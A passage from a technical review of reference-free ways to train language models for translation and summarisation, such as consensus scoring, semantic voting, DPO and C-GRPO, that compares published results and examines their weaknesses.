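Zhang and colleagues compared this robust centre with a plain average on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For vectors of length 1, distance from the plain average ranks answers in the same order as the consensus score, so the comparison also tests whether reducing the influence of outliers helps. The robust centre gave higher accuracy at all three model sizes, with 61.3 percent against 57.1 for 0.6 billion parameters, 73.9 against 68.5 for 1.7 billion, and 82.3 against 77.9 for 4 billion. A version that split the answers into two groups and used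 the centre of one of them scored between the two at every size.

The method is based on the observation that correct answers cluster while wrong ones scatter. Among 1,000 answers to a GSM8K problem, the 913 correct ones had an average distance of 0.249 from the centre, compared with 1.029 for the 34 clearly wrong ones. But more than nine in ten answers were correct, so the centre was bound to lie among the correct ones. The example doesn't show what happens in the harder case, when the model usually gets a question wrong in the same way.

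Two other results are also reasons for caution. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 78.5 percent with Latent-GRPO but only 42.1 percent when trained against the true answers. A gap that large suggests a fault in the baseline more than an advantage of hidden states. The smallest model's average over five other benchmarks fell from 39.5 to 37.2 after training on a mixture of reasoning problems, although the two larger models improved.

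All the training sets consisted of reasoning tasks: GSM8K, MATH and Open-Platypus, a collection that covers mathematics, logic, science and some programming. Zhang and colleagues list open-ended text among the uses they have not yet explored. Success in mathematics does not guarantee success with open-ended text. A mathematical solution usually ends with its answer, so the last hidden state is likely to carry information about that answer. A translation may end with a full stop, and the hidden state at that token may carry little information about an error in the first clause.

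Hidden states require almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway, but unlike a separate embedding model, they are not independent of the model being trained. They change during training, and the model could in principle get more reward by ending all its answers alike. The argument of Steck and colleagues also seems to apply. A language model computes its predictions from dot products between its last hidden state and a table of token vectors, and scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not determine the right scale for each of their entries.

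### Keeping only the largest cluster

To remove outliers, Jiang and colleagues first discard samples that do not present the answer in the requested format. They then cluster the embeddings of the rest with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. It finds regions where many points lie close together and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

HDBSCAN has two main parameters, which Jiang and colleagues call $k$ and $m$. It measures how crowded the area around a point is by the distance to nearby points, and $k$ sets how many nearby points it considers. It then links points at gradually increasing distances and looks for groups that stay together over a wide range of distances. A group needs at least $m$ members to count as a cluster, and points that belong to no cluster count as noise. Semantic voting uses $m = 5$ and $k = 2$ by default.

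Only samples in the largest cluster count in the vote. If 50 of the 64 samples are English paraphrases, six are still in German and eight are unrelated fragments, filtering would normally keep the 50 paraphrases and discard the other 14. The remaining samples are compared only with one another, so the German text no longer affects which English version wins.

Whether this step is necessary depends on the model. When Jiang and colleagues left it out, Llama-1B did consistently worse, while Qwen-1.5B did as well or slightly better. They attribute the difference to Llama-1B's larger share of off-topic samples. Clustering could not replace the consensus score, since results dropped for both models when they took the preferred output from the largest cluster and the dispreferred one from the smallest, without scoring the samples.

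Jiang and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms. OPTICS, which is closely related to HDBSCAN, gave similar results. Its average BLEU was 19.08 for Qwen-1.5B, compared with 18.44 for HDBSCAN, and 4.98 for Llama-1B, compared with 5.13. Mean Shift, which moves each point towards the densest area nearby, reached 19.04 for Qwen-1.5B but only 3.85 for Llama-1B, barely above the untrained model's 3.60. They count this as an improvement, but the n-MQM scores for the four languages average 8.80 (not 6.93, as printed), slightly below the untrained model's 8.90. So a filter that suits the model badly can lose most of the benefit of training.

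They recommend a larger minimum cluster size, $m$. They tested values of $m$ from 3 to 6 on German-to-English translation, each with every smaller value of $k$, and larger values of $m$ generally worked better. The same pattern appeared for Llama-1B on news summaries. At $m = 6$, the choice of $k$ also mattered less. With small values of $m$, the algorithm tends to break the samples into many tiny clusters. Very random sampling can also make the algorithm fail, because the samples become too incoherent to form clusters.

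Fragmentation can do more harm than losing samples, because it can split the vote again. Suppose 48 of 64 translations are correct but come in four wordings of 12 samples each, and the other 16 are identical and wrong. If HDBSCAN puts each wording in a separate cluster, the largest cluster is the wrong one and the filter discards every correct translation. Without the filter, the consensus score might have favoured the correct translations. With similarities of 0.95 within a wording, 0.90 between correct wordings and 0.85 between correct and wrong samples, a correct translation would score 0.882 and a wrong one 0.872. A minimum cluster size above 12 would stop each correct wording from forming its own cluster, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one that large.

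### Correct answers in the minority

Even when the clusters match the meanings perfectly, the filter discards a correct reading if only a minority of the samples contain it. The German word "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench. If 24 samples have a man waiting outside a bank and eight have him waiting by a bench, the filter removes those eight before the vote, even if the rest of the article makes clear that he is in a park.

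The minority would rarely have won anyway. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, work out when a smaller group of matching answers can beat a larger one under a method that takes account of how similar the reasoning is within each group. With $n$ correct samples and a larger number $M$ of wrong ones, the correct group wins only if

$$c_{\text{correct}} > \frac{M - 1}{n - 1}\, c_{\text{wrong}},$$

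where $c$ is the similarity between members of the same group. The consensus score leads to the same condition if samples from different groups have a similarity of zero. For eight samples against 24, the correct group would have to be about 3.3 times as coherent. Translations of the same sentence resemble one another even when they disagree about a word, which makes the requirement less severe. But if the similarity is 0.9 within the majority and 0.7 between the groups, the minority still needs a similarity of 1.36 among its own members, and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

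The filter changes how training treats outputs outside the largest cluster. Semantic voting takes both outputs of a DPO pair from that cluster, using the top-ranked one as preferred and the bottom-ranked one as dispreferred. The translations with the bench are therefore used as neither. Without the filter, one of them could easily rank last and become the output that training pushes the model away from. The filter thus prevents the model from learning the correct minority reading, but it also prevents training from penalising that reading directly.

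Mehrish and Vascon also weight each answer by the model's confidence in the text it produced, which recovers some minority answers. A smaller group can win if the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, their method raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Without either the confidence weights or the similarity of the reasoning, the advantage nearly vanished. The benchmarks were mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where a program can group matching answers exactly. For a translation, the groups would depend on the embedding model, and the confidence weights would favour the wrong reading whenever the translation model is confidently mistaken.

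## Turning the scores into training

Once every sample for an input has a consensus score, a developer can train the model to copy the highest-scoring sample, to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, or to make each sample more or less likely according to its score. With the same scores, one method can reward an output that another penalises. Among the five invented translations of "A factory delivered 40 buses in March", for example, the correct versions $a_1$ to $a_3$ scored 0.602, 0.586 and 0.580. The translation $a_4$, which says 14 buses instead of 40, scored 0.576, and the irrelevant sentence $a_5$ scored 0.240.

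### Copying the winning sample

The simplest method treats the winner as if a person had written it. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, tested this on English-to-German translation with a model of 375 million parameters. For each English sentence, the model draws 256 translations. BLEURT compares them with one another, and the one with the highest average becomes the training target. The model then learns to reproduce it by ordinary supervised training, which minimises

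$$-\sum_t \log \pi(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the winner's tokens and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each next token. Afterwards the model translates new sentences with beam search, without drawing or comparing samples.

In the bus example, the target would be $a_1$, "The factory delivered 40 buses in March." Training doesn't use the other four samples, so the sentence with 14 buses gets neither a reward nor a penalty. The winning margin has no effect either, so $a_1$ would be the same target if it had won by 0.001.

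To separate the effect of selection from that of extra training, Finkelstein and colleagues also trained the model on its own beam-search translations. That lowered its COMET score from 57.8 to 57.1, while training on the selected translations raised it to 58.0. The gain was not statistically significant with about 30,000 training sentences, though it grew with 200,000. The researchers still used a development set with human reference translations to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

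The winners can also come from a stronger model. Finkelstein and colleagues got larger gains by training on winners from PaLM-2 Bison, a Google language model. They had first trained Bison on human translations, so these gains depend indirectly on references.

### Preferring the best sample to the worst

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use more of the ranking. They sample 8 to 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, rank them by consensus score with BLEURT as the similarity measure, and form pairs of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked translation. The only human translations at this stage are two examples in the prompt. DPO then minimises, for each pair,

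$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy of it from before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the dispreferred one.

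A small coefficient $\beta$ lets the model drift far from where it started, because the model has to move further to reach the same loss. For the loss to fall to 0.13, the product of $\beta$ and the bracket must reach 2. With $\beta = 0.7$, this requires the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities to grow about 17-fold. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio has to grow nearly 500 million-fold, which is possible because a sentence's probability is the product of many token probabilities.

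Yang and colleagues found that this drift can make translations worse. On Chinese-to-English translation, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raised BLEURT, the measure used for the ranking, from 60.3 to 64.5. But BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9 and COMET from 77.0 to 71.3, and the outputs became repetitive. With $\beta = 0.7$, which they adopted, BLEURT rose less, to 63.3, but BLEU stayed at 16.4 and COMET rose to 77.7, so choosing by BLEURT alone would have selected a worse model.

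They also compared ways of choosing the pairs. Pairing only the best and worst samples worked about as well as adding the middle one, which gives two pairs per sentence. Pairing each sample with the next one in the ranking worked less well, and the gap was largest with the most samples. With 32 samples, consecutive pairs brought BLOOMZ to a BLEURT score of 60.4, barely above the untrained model's 59.6, while best-and-worst pairs brought it to 63.9. Adjacent samples in a long ranking have nearly equal scores, so their order is often wrong or meaningless. In the bus example, one consecutive pair would teach the model to prefer "In March the factory supplied 40 buses" to "The plant shipped 40 buses in March" because it scored 0.006 higher.

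Semantic voting also pairs the best sample with the worst, but only within the largest cluster. Without that filter, the bus example gives the pair $a_1$ and $a_5$, which teaches the model to avoid irrelevant sentences and nothing about numbers. If the filter removes $a_5$, the loser becomes $a_4$, and the pair teaches the model to prefer 40 buses to 14. (With so few samples, the default minimum cluster size of five would leave no cluster at all, so the four remaining translations stand in for a larger group.)

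The filtered pair is more useful but riskier. DPO lowers the probability of the whole losing sentence, so "handed over" becomes less likely along with "14". Every pair also has a loser, even if all the samples are good. If the model had produced only the three correct translations, "The plant shipped 40 buses in March" would have scored lowest, and training would have pushed the model away from a correct sentence with less typical wording. Once the pair exists, the loss does not depend on the scores, so a gap of 0.03 counts as much as one of 0.36.

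### Using the score as the reward

GRPO uses every sample, and Ichihara and colleagues call their version C-GRPO. As with the majority vote, GRPO takes each sample's reward, here its consensus score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the sample's advantage, and training reinforces samples whose advantage is positive. The model draws new samples throughout training, whereas the experiments with winners and pairs prepared their data beforehand.

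The table gives the advantages for the bus example. For the last column, the four remaining translations are scored only against one another, which gives scores of 0.6775, 0.6575, 0.6500 and 0.6450.

| Sample | Advantage with $a_5$ in the group | Advantage without $a_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, correct | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| $a_2$, correct | +0.50 | 0 |
| $a_3$, correct | +0.46 | −0.61 |
| $a_4$, 14 buses | +0.43 | −1.01 |
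| $a_5$, irrelevant | −2.00 | – |

When the group includes the irrelevant sentence, GRPO reinforces the translation with the wrong number almost as strongly as two of the correct ones. The outlier pulls the average down and inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other four.

Without the irrelevant sentence, GRPO penalises the translation with the wrong number, as it should. But it also penalises "The plant shipped 40 buses in March", which is correct, and gives no reward to "In March the factory supplied 40 buses". The scores of the four translations differ by at most about 0.03, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.012, turns this into a difference of 2.6 between advantages. With the irrelevant sentence included, the gap between the best and worst scores is much larger, but it also becomes a difference of 2.6. GRPO thus gives a group of near-equal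 paraphrases about as much influence on the model as a group with one useless output.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of each output. Without the outlier, the advantages in the example would be about +0.020, 0, −0.008 and −0.013, so small differences in score would have only a small effect. The variant did better than C-GRPO on average in translation, but its results in summarisation were mixed. It does not help with the outlier, because subtracting only the average still gives the sentence with 14 buses a positive advantage of 0.059.

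GRPO usually also includes a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Ichihara and colleagues set its weight to zero, so nothing in their reward discourages drift. They instead limit the change with a low learning rate and with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. Given what happened to Yang and colleagues with a small $\beta$, it is sensible to check a model trained this way on a measure that wasn't used for the reward. Ichihara and colleagues use COMET for translations and a version of ROUGE-L for summaries.

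### Unstable runs and graded rewards

Jiang and colleagues chose DPO for semantic voting because they expected it to tolerate wrong labels. Consensus scores rank some pairs of samples in the wrong order, and using only the highest- and lowest-scoring samples avoids most pairs whose scores are too close to order reliably.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a GRPO version with the consensus score as the reward. On the four sets for translation into English, it was competitive on average with two other GRPO methods that need no references, but its results fluctuated noticeably from run to run. Results also fluctuated for a method that rewards samples with their negative entropy, while a method that gives all the samples in a cluster the same reward was much more stable. They concluded that continuous scores cause the instability, because they rank every sample above or below every other, and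 many of these comparisons are wrong.

To test this, they replaced the scores with five grades. The top fifth of the samples got a 5, the next fifth a 4, and so on down to 1. The fluctuations became much smaller.

This fits their explanation, but grading also limits the influence of outliers, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. In the bus example, the five samples would get the grades 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which become advantages of +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. The sentence with 14 buses now gets a penalty even though the irrelevant sentence is still in the group, because grading uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Grading also does not solve the problem of near-equal paraphrases, since the lowest fifth of a group gets a 1 even if every sample in it is good.

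Continuous rewards don't always make training unstable. Ichihara and colleagues ran C-GRPO three times with different random seeds on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The ROUGE score, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.009 for Llama-3-8B and 0.004 for Mistral-7B. Their experiments differed from those of Jiang and colleagues in the similarity measure, the data and the task, so the cause of the difference in stability is unclear.

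### Published settings

The table lists the main settings of each method.

| | Finkelstein and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Ichihara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Copying the winner | DPO | DPO | GRPO |
| Similarity measure | BLEURT | BLEURT | SimCSE embeddings | BLEURT |
| Samples per input | 256 | 8 to 32 | 64 | 32 for translation, 16 for summaries |
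| Temperature | Not applicable | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DPO coefficient $\beta$ | – | 0.7 | 0.4 | – |
| Passes over the training data | Until the best development score | 1 | 4 | 2 for translation, 1 for summaries |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. Jiang and colleagues also use a top-p value of 0.9, so the program draws only from the smallet set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Finkelstein and colleagues instead exclude every token with a probability below 0.02.

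The samples must differ enough for the ranking to be informative, but be similar enough for a consensus to exist. Jiang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.3 to 2.0 and sample counts from 16 to 128, all on German-to-English translation. Temperatures below 1.0 worked better than higher ones, and results with 16 samples fluctuated more. They recommend a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0 and at least 32 samples.

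Yang and colleagues needed fewer samples than semantic voting did. Pairing the best and worst of 8 samples gave a BLEURT score of 63.3, and using 16 or 32 samples gave 63.9. Semantic voting may need more because it has to find clusters before it can score, which is harder with few samples. C-GRPO also worked with small groups. In English-to-Japanese translation, Ichihara and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and only Mistral-7B with groups of 4 did worse than MBR decoding with the same number of samples.

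### Badly formatted outputs as losers

Standard semantic voting discards outputs that do not put the final answer inside a particular marker, where a program can find it. In a variant, Jiang and colleagues used these outputs as the dispreferred ones in the training pairs, which directly trains the model to follow the format.

For Llama-1B, this variant improved on standard semantic voting. Averaged over the four languages, BLEU rose from 5.13 to 6.90, and n-MQM from 9.70 to 11.17. (The paper's table labels the comparison row as the untrained model, but the figures match those for standard semantic voting in the main results.) For Qwen-1.5B, BLEU fell from 18.44 to 15.73, close to the untrained model's 15.12, so the variant lost most of the benefit of training.

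Jiang and colleagues suggest that these pairs train models on format at the expense of meaning, which helps a model that often breaks the format but hinders one that rarely does. Some of Llama-1B's gain may therefore come from the program being able to extract more of its answers, rather than from better translations. A developer could check by counting the extractable answers before and after training.

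### Computing costs

Jiang and colleagues report that semantic voting builds its pairs in 0.1 to 5 percent of the time needed by methods in which the model evaluates its own outputs, and that this time does not grow with the size of the model being trained. The figure evidently excludes drawing the samples, which takes longer with a larger model. It also excludes the training itself. Suppose sampling takes 10 hours, self-judging another 10 and training 2. If semantic voting took 1 percent as long as self-judging, the 10 hours of self-judging would become six minutes. The total would fall from 22 hours to about 12, a saving of about 45 percent rather than 99.

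Scoring with BLEURT takes much more computation. Finkelstein and colleagues needed about 7.65 minutes on one Google TPUv4 chip to score 256 candidates for each source sentence, or about 25,500 chip-hours for 200,000 sentences. Selecting a candidate by quality estimation, which needs only one run per candidate, took 4.2 seconds per sentence on an older chip. They found that with quality estimation, 32 candidates worked as well as 256. If the same were true of selection by agreement, which they did not test, the number of comparisons would fall by a factor of 64.

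C-GRPO also has to run BLEURT throughout training. One pass over the 5,000 XSum training articles, with 16 samples each, takes 1.28 million comparisons under the published formula. Ichihara and colleagues report that training and evaluation together took about five hours on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, while MBR decoding took about two hours for every 500 articles. They estimate that training saves time overall after roughly 1,300 summaries. Someone with only a few hundred articles to summarise would save computing time by using MBR decoding instead of training the model. The 1,300 figure would be higher if MBR decoding used a faster similarity measure, such as sentence embeddings, and training time stayed the same.

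## Measured gains in translation and summarisation

Jiang and colleagues tested semantic voting on three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models translated German, French, Russian and Spanish texts from WMT24++, a collection of translation test sets, into English. They also summarised 1,000 news articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 medical texts from PubMed.

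Each model trained on the texts it was later tested on, but without the references. TTRL does the same in mathematics. The main results therefore show how much a model can improve on a fixed set of texts, and a separate experiment covers new texts.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with self-judging and with entropy minimisation, keeping the DPO settings the same and changing only the pairs. For self-judging, the preferred sample had the highest grade and the rejected one the lowest. For entropy minimisation, the preferred sample had the lowest entropy and the rejected one the highest. The table shows selected results.

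| Model and task | Measure | Untrained | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, French | BLEU | 13.63 | 6.73 | 19.77 | 20.34 |
| Qwen-7B, German | BLEU | 16.42 | 18.34 | 7.32 | 20.19 |
| Llama-3B, Russian | BLEU | 3.63 | 1.26 | 11.34 | 5.42 |
| Llama-8B, German | BLEU | 20.22 | 20.83 | 0 | 20.76 |
| Qwen-7B, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 16.44 | 7.49 | 17.65 | 20.69 |
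| Llama-8B, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 20.68 | 0.08 | 23.23 | 20.72 |
| Llama-3B, PubMed | ROUGE-L | 27.77 | 23.01 | 29.35 | 27.67 |

The comparison leaves out three combinations of model and data set because the untrained model gave no valid answers. The other 33 have two scores each, one for word overlap and one from a trained scorer. Semantic voting raised 64 of these 66 scores and left one unchanged. The remaining score, Llama-3B's ROUGE-L on PubMed, fell from 27.77 to 27.67. That contradicts the paper's claim of improvement in every setting, but the fall is too small to matter much. Self-judging lowered 42 of the 66 scores and entropy minimisation lowered 30, some of them drastically.

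Semantic voting produced large gains where the untrained model scored poorly, as with Qwen-1.5B translating from French and Qwen-7B on PubMed, where ROUGE-L rose from 18.81 to 29.63. Llama-8B was already the best translator of the six models and gained only 0.4 to 0.6 BLEU in each language. Its n-MQM from German rose from 20.12 to 20.92, which corresponds to a fall in the error score from about 3.97 to 3.78 on a scale of 25. Its scores on CNN/DailyMail barely changed.

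Entropy minimisation was much better than semantic voting for one model, Llama-3B, where it scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tripled the BLEU score for translation from Russian. But it ruined Llama-8B's translations from German and cut Qwen-7B's BLEU score by more than half. Anyone reading the outputs would notice failures that large, but a smaller loss, such as Llama-8B's fall from 24.32 to 22.35 BLEU on translation from French, would be hard to detect without references. Developers who have no references may therefore prefer a method with smaller but steadier gains.

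Entropy minimisation also moved the two kinds of measure in opposite directions. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised Llama-8B's ROUGE-L by 2.6 points and lowered its BLEURT score from 45.48 to 44.78. On PubMed, ROUGE-L rose by 4.4 points and BLEURT fell by 2.1. Semantic voting raised both scores slightly on both datasets.

### Better text or better formatting

The grading program read only the text inside the required marker and evidently scored missing answers as zero. After entropy minimisation, Llama-8B scored an n-MQM of 0 on translation from German. Even the worst possible translation would score just under 4, so the program had probably found no usable answers.

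Some of the largest gains from semantic voting may therefore reflect a larger number of usable answers rather than better ones. This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues do not report how many answers the program could extract before and after training, but several of their figures support it.

The untrained Qwen-7B had an n-MQM of 16.39 when translating from German, well below the 19.12 of Qwen-1.5B, a model from the same family with about a fifth of the parameters. The larger model is unlikely to translate worse, but it writes longer reasoning before its answer. The researchers raised its length limit from 512 to 800 tokens so that fewer outputs would stop too early, though some probably still did.

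Qwen-7B's results on CNN/DailyMail fit the same explanation. ROUGE-L rose from 16.44 to 20.69 and BLEURT from 33.90 to 42.61, both increases of 26 percent. Better summaries would be unlikely to raise two such different measures by the same proportion. If four in five answers had been usable before training and all of them afterwards, both scores would have risen by 25 percent with no change in the quality of the summaries. Llama-3B's scores on the same articles rose by 27 and 25 percent.

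However, both outputs in every training pair follow the required format, so the pairs do not directly reward format compliance. Training could still affect compliance indirectly, for example by shortening the reasoning so that more answers fit within the limit.

Answering in the right format more often makes a model more useful, but there are simpler ways to achieve this than training. In a critique of reinforcement learning results in mathematics, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The prompts for semantic voting described the format but contained no worked examples. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one given such examples would show how much of the gain requires training.

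### New texts and translation out of English

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B on WMT24++, then tested them without further training on translation test sets from 2014 and 2019 to see whether the improvement carried over. Qwen-1.5B's average BLEU score was 20.91, compared with 18.60 before training on WMT24++. Llama-1B's was 8.19, compared with 7.31.

Most of Qwen-1.5B's gain came from French, where its score rose from 19.45 to 25.27. Its average gain over the other three languages was about 1.2 points. The model had also gained most in French on the original texts. Both tests used the same French prompt, so training may have corrected a fault in how the model responded to it. Llama-1B's score fell only in French, from 11.03 to 9.64. The experiment covered only the two smallest models, so it does not show whether Llama-8B's small gains would hold on new texts.

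Translation out of English left more room for improvement. With BGE-M3 as the embedding model, semantic voting raised the average BLEU score over the four languages from 14.1 to 16.5 for Qwen-7B and from 18.9 to 19.8 for Llama-8B. Qwen-7B improved most when translating into German, where its n-MQM rose from 16.53 to 20.58, equivalent to a fall in the error score from about 5.0 to 3.9. Llama-8B gained between 0.6 and 1.4 BLEU in each language, more than it gained when translating into English. As in the main experiment, these models were trained and tested on the same texts.

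### Results for C-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues tested C-GRPO on texts not used in training. For translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German, they trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on source texts from the WMT competitions of 2021 to 2023 and tested them on the 2024 texts. The table gives the average COMET score across the three languages, where 1 is roughly the top of the scale.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Both models |
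|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Copying the winners of MBR decoding | 0.766 | 0.577 | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.711 |
| GRPO with self-judging | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| C-GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| C-GRPO, Dr. GRPO variant | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.748 |

On average, C-GRPO scored about the same as MBR decoding, which needs 32 samples for every sentence it translates. But MBR decoding did better than C-GRPO on Llama, and self-judging did better than C-GRPO on Mistral. Only the Dr. GRPO variant beat both MBR decoding and self-judging on both models.

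Copying the winners was the best method for Llama and the worst for Mistral, where it left the model below its starting point. The paper describes the Dr. GRPO variant as the best reference-free method for Llama, but copying scored higher in its results, at 0.766 against 0.754. The table has no estimate of run-to-run variation, so the gap of 0.005 between C-GRPO and self-judging in the last column is not evidence that either is better.

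A trained model can in principle do better than MBR decoding, which can only choose among the original model's samples. If none of the 32 samples is good, MBR decoding cannot produce a good output. Training can make rare good outputs more common, and the trained model's samples may then include still better ones.

The gains are clearest in summarisation. Ichihara and colleagues scored summaries of 500 new XSum articles with ROUGE-Lsum, which applies ROUGE-L sentence by sentence. MBR decoding raised Llama's score only from 0.362 to 0.365, while C-GRPO raised it to 0.410. In an article-by-article comparison, evidently for Llama, C-GRPO's summary scored higher than MBR decoding's on 384 articles and lower on 116. Either method raised Mistral's score from 0.231 to 0.247, while the Dr. GRPO variant left it almost unchanged at 0.232.

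The BLEURT results for the same task, reported in a separate table, were less favourable. C-GRPO raised Llama's BLEURT score against the references from 0.626 to 0.643 and lowered Mistral's from 0.641 to 0.637. Llama's summaries therefore shared many more words with the references after training but improved little on BLEURT, which is meant to measure similarity in meaning. A more suitable length or a more uniform style could produce that pattern.

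The researchers repeated the XSum experiment with other open models. Most improved, but the versions of Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters got clearly worse. Of the 14 models they list, Mistral-Small is the largest, with about 22 billion parameters, and the rest have 8 billion or fewer.

### Self-judging as a competitor

In both studies, the self-judging model grades one output at a time, and the results were erratic. Ichihara and colleagues found that self-judging lowered Llama's ROUGE-Lsum on XSum from 0.362 to 0.254, although it was competitive in translation.

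Its success in translation also depended on the prompt that asked for the grade. With another published prompt, the average COMET score fell from 0.707 to 0.465, according to the paper's text, though the scores for the separate languages average to 0.714 and 0.456. Either way, the models translated far worse after training with the second prompt than with no training. The first prompt asks for a single decimal between 0 and 1, while the second asks for written feedback followed by a whole number from 1 to 5, so part of the fall may come from small models handling that format badly. Training with the first prompt also gave a reward of 0 to any translation containing text in the wrong language, an advantage that C-GRPO lacked.

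The consensus score needs no grading prompt, which removes one source of failure. It still depends on other choices, and the embedding model made a large difference for Llama-1B.

Neither study tested stronger forms of self-judging, such as the one in *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). *SERL* had Qwen3-8B compare its outputs in pairs, on the grounds that picking the better of two texts is easier than grading one. Each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Only comparisons between outputs of similar length count, because models tend to favour longer texts. The model also earns a reward as a judge when its verdicts agree with the overall ranking.

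On CNN/DailyMail, summaries from this model won 59.5 percent of comparisons against those from a version trained with ordinary self-judging. They won 99 percent against a version trained to maximise ROUGE-L against the references, but they were nearly five times as long, so that result may reflect length more than quality. Ou and colleagues did not include a consensus method. The two main studies therefore support the claim that agreement beats simple grading by a small model more often than not, but they do not show how agreement would compare with pairwise judging.

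C-GRPO also raised accuracy on JBBQ, a Japanese three-choice test of social bias. Llama improved from 42.6 to 49.0 percent and Mistral from 26.8 to 34.4 percent, and both models scored higher than with self-judging. Mistral's final score is still only about what random guessing would achieve.

### Random rewards

A model can improve during training even when the reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

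According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and there are three competing explanations. The first is that GRPO limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, which *Spurious Rewards* argues can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that strong models can gain from random rewards regardless of their family.

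*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that updates with random rewards mainly change the entropy of the outputs. That could matter for translation too, since entropy minimisation alone greatly improved Llama-3B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares versions of a model saved at different stages of its initial training. At one stage, correct rewards already help while random ones do little, which suggests that the model has relevant knowledge but cannot yet readily use it. A gain from random rewards therefore suggests that the model can already readily use the abilities involved.

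Ichihara and colleagues accounted for such effects by including a version of GRPO in which each reward is a random number unrelated to the text. This version raised the average COMET score by 0.022, about a fifth of C-GRPO's gain of 0.103. On XSum it lowered ROUGE-Lsum for both models, so GRPO training alone cannot explain Llama's gain there.

The average for translation conceals a large difference between languages. Random rewards raised Llama's COMET score for translation into Chinese from 0.667 to 0.720, almost as much as C-GRPO, which raised it to 0.723. They raised Mistral's from 0.576 to 0.677, about three quarters of C-GRPO's gain. Random rewards made almost no difference on average for translation into Japanese and German. C-GRPO's gains in Chinese are therefore weak evidence for the value of rewarding agreement. Its gain with Llama in Japanese, from 0.530 to 0.759, is strong evidence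 because random rewards lowered that score slightly, to 0.516.

### Reversed pairs

Jiang and colleagues used a different control, in which they swapped the labels in the usual pairs so that DPO trained the model to prefer the sample with the lowest consensus score to the one with the highest. If the scores carried no information, swapping the labels would make no difference.

Models trained on reversed pairs always did worse than those trained on normal pairs, and nearly always worse than the untrained model. The losses were generally larger where normal training had helped more. In a few cases, training on reversed pairs still produced a small improvement, which suggests that training had some effect regardless of the labels.

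The two results together give a rough estimate of that effect. If training adds $g$ points whatever the labels and the correct order adds another $s$, normal pairs change the score by $g + s$ and reversed pairs by $g - s$, so $g$ is the average of the two changes. If normal pairs raised BLEU by 2 points and reversed pairs lowered it by 2, $g$ would be 0. If reversed pairs lowered it by only 1, $g$ would be half a point. The effects may not simply add in real training, but losses about as large as the gains imply that most of the improvement depends on the order.

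Normal and reversed pairs contain the same well-formatted outputs, so exposure to the format cannot explain why one order helps and the other harms. But this control does not show what makes the higher-ranked sample better, because samples with typical wording might also tend to be more complete or less likely to be in the wrong language, and reversing the pairs reverses all of these together.

### Metric bias

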